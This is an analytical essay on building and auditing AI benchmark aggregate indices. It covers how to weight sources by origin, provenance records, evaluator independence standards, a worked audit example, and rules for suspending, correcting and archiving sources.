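The ordinary median fails completely in the last column, because five of nine sources are a majority. Taking the median across origins solves this, but it needs scores on a common scale and ignores much of what a model does unusually well or badly. If the benchmarks measure different abilities, a model could excel on two of the five origins and get no credit for it.

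The mean of origin averages limits any one origin to a fifth of the weight, but it gives each lone source more weight, so that source's errors affect the result more. Whether this improves precision depends on how strongly errors correlate within an origin. Suppose each source has a standard error of 5 points. If errors within the large origin correlate at 0.7, the standard error is 2.7 points for the ordinary mean and 2.2 for the mean of origin averages. If all errors are independent, the figures are 1.7 and 2.0, so the ordinary mean is more precise. The two methods are equally precise at a correlation of 0.26.

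It is often unclear what should count as an origin. The nine components of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index come from about seven makers, if the two Terminal-Bench tests count as one. Weighting makers equally would cut the share of Artificial Analysis's own tests from 30% to 14%, but nearly triple the share of Zapier's test of office workflows, from 5% to 14%. Grouping the components by how they are marked gives about five origins, and weighting those equally would cut the share of the tests that GPT-5.6 Luna marks from 30% to 20%. AA-Omniscience is grouped with AA-Briefcase by maker, but with HLE-Diamond by marking method.

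A cap changes the aggregator's chosen weights less than equal weighting does. The aggregator keeps those weights unless one origin exceeds a limit, such as 20%. It then scales that origin down and the others up. Zapier's test would stay close to its intended 5%. The limit is a matter of judgement, and a company could evade it by publishing tests under several names.

Grouping sources the wrong way can also hide correlation between them. In the panel of nine AI judges, the most strongly correlated pairs came from different companies, so averaging by company would have treated those judges as independent. An aggregator can guard against this by recomputing the ranking under several groupings, such as by maker, grader, harness and funder. If the leader changes between groupings, the ranking can't reliably order the top places.

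## Recording provenance and auditing sources

The maintainer of an aggregate can collect information such as funding terms and suppliers' names before a failure occurs, and users of the aggregate can ask for it. The maintainer also has to check what the sources report about themselves and decide in advance what to do when one of them fails.

### A provenance record for each score

| Field | What to record | Failure it could have revealed |
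|---|---|---|
| Origin of questions | Who wrote them, from what material | SWE-bench tasks whose answers were in public code |
| Answer-key checks | How many items reviewers checked, how, and how many were wrong | Errors in Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath |
| Data suppliers | Every company that supplied questions, answers or markers | Papers that shared Surgisphere's database; benchmarks exposed to the Mercor breach |
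| Harness version | Software, prompts, tools, grader, effort setting and number of attempts | The 36-point gap between two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Operator | Who ran the test, and any tie to the model's developer | Self-reported and independent scores in one chart for Grok 4.5 |
| Funder | Who paid for the benchmark and for the run | OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath |
| Developer access | Which developers have the questions or answers, or can practise on them | OpenAI's access to most FrontierMath solutions |
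| Unreported runs | How many variants and attempts the developer left out | Private variants on Chatbot Arena |
| Contamination status | The check used, its result and the smallest effect it could detect | GPQA questions in the training data of Soofi S |
| Date | When the test ran, and on which version of the questions | Scores from before and after FrontierMath's correction |

The record also needs the exact model version, which would have prevented the confusion over Llama 4 Maverick.

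Each field should distinguish "none", "unknown" and "withheld". Epoch AI could have listed FrontierMath's funder as "AI company, name withheld by contract" to warn readers, if its contract had allowed it.

A provenance record can be false. Surgisphere's, for example, would have listed hundreds of hospitals as data suppliers. An auditor can still use the record to decide what to check, and a source's refusal to support an entry with evidence is a reason to doubt it.

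### What existing formats record

The closest existing scheme is Every Eval Ever, a file format and public repository for test results. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, launched it in February 2026. Each record must identify the source, the evaluation software and its version, the model and the scores (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026). Another field records whether the model's developer, an independent party or the record's contributor ran the test.

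These fields can explain some contradictions. Meta's LLaMA 65B has two published MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8, which came from different harnesses. The repository keeps both and shows which harness produced each.

The format covers only part of the record proposed above. It requires an entry's creation date but makes the test date optional, so an old score can appear with only a recent date. None of its main fields covers answer-key checks, funders, developer access, unreported runs or contamination. Contributors can put these in a section for additional details, but an aggregator cannot count on finding them there.

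By May 2026 the repository held about 230,000 results from 2,273 benchmarks. The service that ran the model was missing or unknown for over 98% of those results. Batzner and colleagues kept the list of required fields short because a strict standard would have excluded most existing results.

The repository also relies on fewer sources than its size suggests. alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers, supplies 71% of the results. Hugging Face supplies another 12%, or 27,444 results. That is exactly six for each of 4,574 models, so they almost certainly come from the old Open LLM Leaderboard. The published list of top models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", so the reported total of 22,235 models is probably too high.

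There are some signs of wider use. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to display a result on a model's page with a link to the full record. Developers at Drupal, an open-source project for building websites, have proposed the format for their own AI tests. Neither shows how many evaluators fill in the records themselves rather than leaving volunteers to copy published scores.

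*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) joined the repository's results to documentation about the benchmarks and measured what was missing. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers gave none.

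These figures do not independently confirm the gaps that Batzner and colleagues found, because both teams used the same repository. Some blanks may also exist because whoever copied the result left out information that the evaluators had recorded. Someone comparing scores in the repository still can't see that information.

Only 1.8% of the pairs had results from more than one party. In 52% of 181 groups of scores that several organisations had reported for the same model and metric, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance variation or differences in setup, so a large gap is a reason to check the settings but doesn't prove an error.

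Benchmark-quality checklists such as BetterBench focus on how a benchmark is designed and documented. Reuel and colleagues compared 15 earlier schemes and tools and found none that combined such documentation with data on individual test runs. They add that evaluators have rarely adopted manual forms, which duplicate work already done for other documents. Their own system therefore extracts what it can from published material.

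That makes adoption easier, but software cannot extract information that was never published. Reuel and colleagues leave pilot runs and changes made during a test to be documented through preregistration, in which evaluators publish their plan beforehand. None of the 635 benchmarks in their data had a link to such a plan. The field for unreported runs, which were the main problem at Chatbot Arena, therefore remains the hardest to fill.

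### Standards for independent evaluators

Calling an evaluator a third party doesn't reveal who pays it. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, addressed this in December 2025 with a standard called AEF-1, which requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* is an example of compliance with the standard. The non-profit evaluator reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It had carried out no paid evaluations. A provenance record needs these details. But Transluce's *Governance* page states that Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so its compliance is not evidence that outsiders have adopted the standard.

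The AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets stricter terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. A company should not own or govern its evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. A supplier of training data such as Mercor would not qualify to evaluate its customers. More than 100 people signed the letter, but signing does not commit a company to anything.

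*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in AEF-1. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under test, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A maintainer can close most of these gaps by asking about them directly. Disclosure helps less with another of Bak-Coleman's objections, that an evaluator may soften its findings to be invited back.

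### How to audit the sources

The audit starts by identifying shared origins. The maintainer sorts the provenance records by supplier, grader, harness, funder and operator, and notes any that appear in more than one record. The maintainer later removes each of these origins in the leave-one-origin-out test.

Reviewers check a random sample of items from each benchmark. The sample should include items that models passed as well as items they failed, because passed items can reveal tests that are too lenient. Reviewers can still miss errors in a random sample, as they did when Epoch AI first sampled FrontierMath.

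The maintainer can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting known errors in the sample. If reviewers find half of the planted errors and report real errors in 5% of the sample, the true rate is probably nearer 10%. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

Rerunning tests reveals a different set of faults, though it does not detect memorised answers. Batzner and colleagues retested three models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM leaderboard and compared the results item by item. On one benchmark, a change in the data software had reordered the rows, so the same selection procedure picked different questions. On another, the open model Pythia had scored zero, with empty answers in the official record, but it gave real answers in the rerun.

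When an audit finds faulty or leaked items, the leaderboard should publish a second score that excludes them. Ganhotra proposes this as part of a norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would also describe how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests impose, what they did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains.

The norm would cover internal benchmarks such as OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)". The launch page for GPT-5.5 gives scores of 73.1% for that model and 68.5% for the previous one, but does not describe the tasks or how anyone checked them. An audit trail would at least let a buyer judge whether the 4.6-point gain was meaningful.

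Calculating a second score on the cleaner subset requires each model's result and the auditors' verdict on every item. Every Eval Ever can store the results, but OpenAI has not published its verdicts for either SWE-bench version. The subset should come from a review of all items or of a random sample, because removing faulty items only from among those that models fail would raise every score.

### A worked example

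Suppose an index gives equal weight to five benchmarks and ranks model X ahead of model Y. Everything in this example is invented.

| Source | Question supplier | Grader | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Public software projects | Tests | 61 | 62 |
| Mathematics | University, paid by X's developer | Program | 54 | 52 |
| Science | Academic group | AI judge J | 70 | 65 |
| Documents | Company S | AI judge J | 72 | 66 |
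| Office work | Company S | Program | 48 | 51 |
| Average | | | 61.0 | 59.2 |

The map shows three origins worth testing: the funding from X's developer, company S and judge J. The maintainer removes each in turn.

| Origin removed | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 59.2 | X by 1.8 |
| Funding from X's developer | 62.8 | 61.0 | X by 1.8 |
| Company S | 61.7 | 59.7 | X by 2.0 |
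| Judge J | 54.3 | 55.0 | Y by 0.7 |

X leads even without the mathematics benchmark, which has the most obvious conflict of interest, so that conflict cannot have decided the ranking. X's lead does depend on the science and documents sources, both scored by judge J. Of the ten ways to remove two of the five sources, only removing these two puts Y ahead. This does not prove that J is biased, since X may really be better at science and documents.

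The maintainer therefore spends the audit budget on judge J. Experts re-mark 400 random answers from each model, half from each benchmark. For X, they find that the judge wrongly accepted 28 answers and wrongly rejected 8, so it overrated X by 20/400, or 5 percentage points. For Y, it wrongly accepted 14 and wrongly rejected 10, so it overrated Y by 4/400, or 1 percentage point.

The judge therefore favoured X by 4 points on two fifths of the index, which accounts for 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points of X's lead. The corrected lead is 0.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 from the sampling of answers alone, so the index no longer shows a clear difference between the two models.

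A review of all 500 coding tasks then finds 100 with faulty tests. X had solved 85 of these and Y 70. On the other 400, X solved 220 (55%) and Y solved 240 (60%). With the cleaner coding score, X's corrected lead of 0.2 becomes a lead of 0.6 for Y, which is still within the margin of error. The maintainer should publish both versions and report a tie, because announcing Y as the new leader would repeat the original mistake.

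### Rules for suspending, correcting and archiving a source

A maintainer who decides what to do after seeing the new ranking can choose whichever rule helps a favoured model. It is better to publish the rules beforehand. An index might, for example, suspend a source if:

- its owner refuses to give auditors the underlying data within 30 days;
- there is credible evidence that its private questions have leaked;
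- reviewers find serious faults in more than 10% of sampled items.

The time limit and the percentage are matters of judgement, but the rules respond to what happened with Surgisphere, Mercor and SWE-bench Verified. While a source is suspended, the index should compare all models on the remaining sources and keep publishing the old version alongside the new one.

Corrections should leave the original visible. In Every Eval Ever, nobody can edit an accepted record. A correction is a new record, and the old one stays with a link to its replacement. If the data was faulty, the maintainers keep the record but mark it as retracted and give a reason, so that people can still reproduce earlier analyses. When two parties disagree about a valid run, the maintainers keep both results and flag the dispute. These rules remain untested, since nobody had yet disputed a record when Batzner and colleagues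 described them.

An archive should hold the questions, answer key, harness and grader as well as the old scores, so that people can still test new models. If the grader is a commercial model, its developer may withdraw it, so the archive should also include a sample of human-marked answers that a later maintainer can use to calibrate a replacement.

The owner of a private test can put these materials in escrow with a neutral custodian, who may release them only under agreed conditions, such as the owner's closure or a formal audit. At launch, the owner also publishes a hash, a short code computed from the files. Any later change to the files would change the hash, so an auditor can confirm that the escrowed questions are the originals. Every Eval Ever already uses hashes to check files of item-level results.

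A public body could act as custodian. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a voluntary programme in which the US standards agency NIST tests models on data that developers cannot see. Its first three tasks all involve image analysis, so it does not yet cover the benchmarks in most capability indices.

### Private questions and public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and its design public. They define the content as the questions, answer key, marking rule and method for combining marks into a score. The design is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

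Truong and colleagues use the SAT, the American college admissions test, as their template. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. AI tests need stricter secrecy, because evaluating a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing hidden questions regularly. To keep scores comparable, a maintainer would have to carry some questions over from one version to the next.

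The proposal to keep the method of combining marks secret conflicts with the audit described above, because outsiders couldn't recompute the ranking with a suspect source removed. Truong and colleagues worry that developers will optimise for a known formula, as they can on Chatbot Arena. They discuss an economic model in which the organiser announces two possible sets of weights and later picks one at random. An index could do this and publish the chosen weights with the results, which would make the formula harder to game and still allow an audit.

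Supporters of full openness object that any hidden part can conceal bias and favours people with privileged access, such as OpenAI with FrontierMath. Practice tests can create a milder form of unequal access. MLCommons (2026), a benchmarking consortium, plans to sell developers private benchmarks that include practice tests for tuning models and official tests for verified results. The "developer access" field should record who has used the practice tests and how often.

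Private questions also seem to do little to keep a benchmark useful for longer, though the evidence is limited. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, ICML, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found high saturation in 29, with no meaningful difference in rate between the 52 public and 8 private ones. With so few private benchmarks and saturation rates near one half, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 19 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a substantial advantage for private benchmarks.

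The finding says very little about leakage. The researchers' saturation index is

S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error. S is near 1 when the top models score almost alike. That can happen because all of them have mastered the task or because all of them have memorised the answers.

A leak to a single model can make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose the best model scores 82% on a 1,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 80%. The researchers' formula gives S = 0.96, which means very high saturation. If leaked answers raise the best score to 95%, S falls to 0.03. Private questions can therefore be worth having even if they saturate as fast as public ones, because a high score on them is better evidence of ability.

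Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. The effect of size is partly built into the saturation index, S, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and so a lower S for the same gap. The standard error is unusually large because the formula treats a test of 1,000 questions as if it had only about 32. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, although their order changed little. The estimate that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is therefore less reliable than their ranking by saturation.

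### Costs, secrecy and shared funders

Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning every result in their repository would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, or at most $1.60 per result. They assume 1,000 short questions per benchmark and about 20 tokens per answer, so the estimate is far too low for models that reason at length or work as agents. A single run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost more than $17,000, which is more than 10,000 times their highest estimate per result.

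Human review is expensive too. In OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench tasks, at least six engineers reviewed each task, for a total of at least 828 reviews. If each review took an hour at $100, 828 reviews would cost about $83,000. A maintainer with a small budget should first run the leave-one-origin-out test, which costs almost nothing, and then pay to check only the origins that can change the result.

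Outsiders can't inspect a developer's secret training data, whatever their budget. For most commercial models, the contamination field will have to contain "unknown" or the result of a check that could have missed a leak. Confidentiality also limits what auditors can publish. An auditor who inspects private questions or a secret contract can report a conclusion, but readers have to trust it, as they do with METR's reports under non-disclosure agreements.

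Auditors can be correlated sources. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's members share staff and funders with one another and with the AI industry. For instance, a board member of METR was a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of another evaluator, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP forecasting panel. Shared staff and funders do not prove that any finding is wrong, so Bak-Coleman's conclusion that companies have captured these evaluators goes further than the evidence. But when two organisations with such ties reach the same conclusion, their agreement should not count as fully independent confirmation.

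Research on evaluation has similar overlaps in authorship. Anka Reuel is an author of *Every Eval Ever*, *Evaluation Cards*, the saturation study and the paper on private benchmarks, and Ganhotra is an author of *Every Eval Ever*. The agreement among these papers that evaluators should document more is therefore partly the opinion of one community.

Donations fund METR, but it also receives model access and tokens from companies it has assessed. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would loosen such ties. The first money would come through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

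Either arrangement would make an evaluator less dependent on any one company, but it would also give many evaluators the same funder. If that funder favoured one method, such as automatic checks by the same AI model, its auditors would tend to miss the same errors. An aggregator that can afford two audits should choose auditors with different funders and different methods. For example, one team could rerun the tests while another has experts re-mark the answers.
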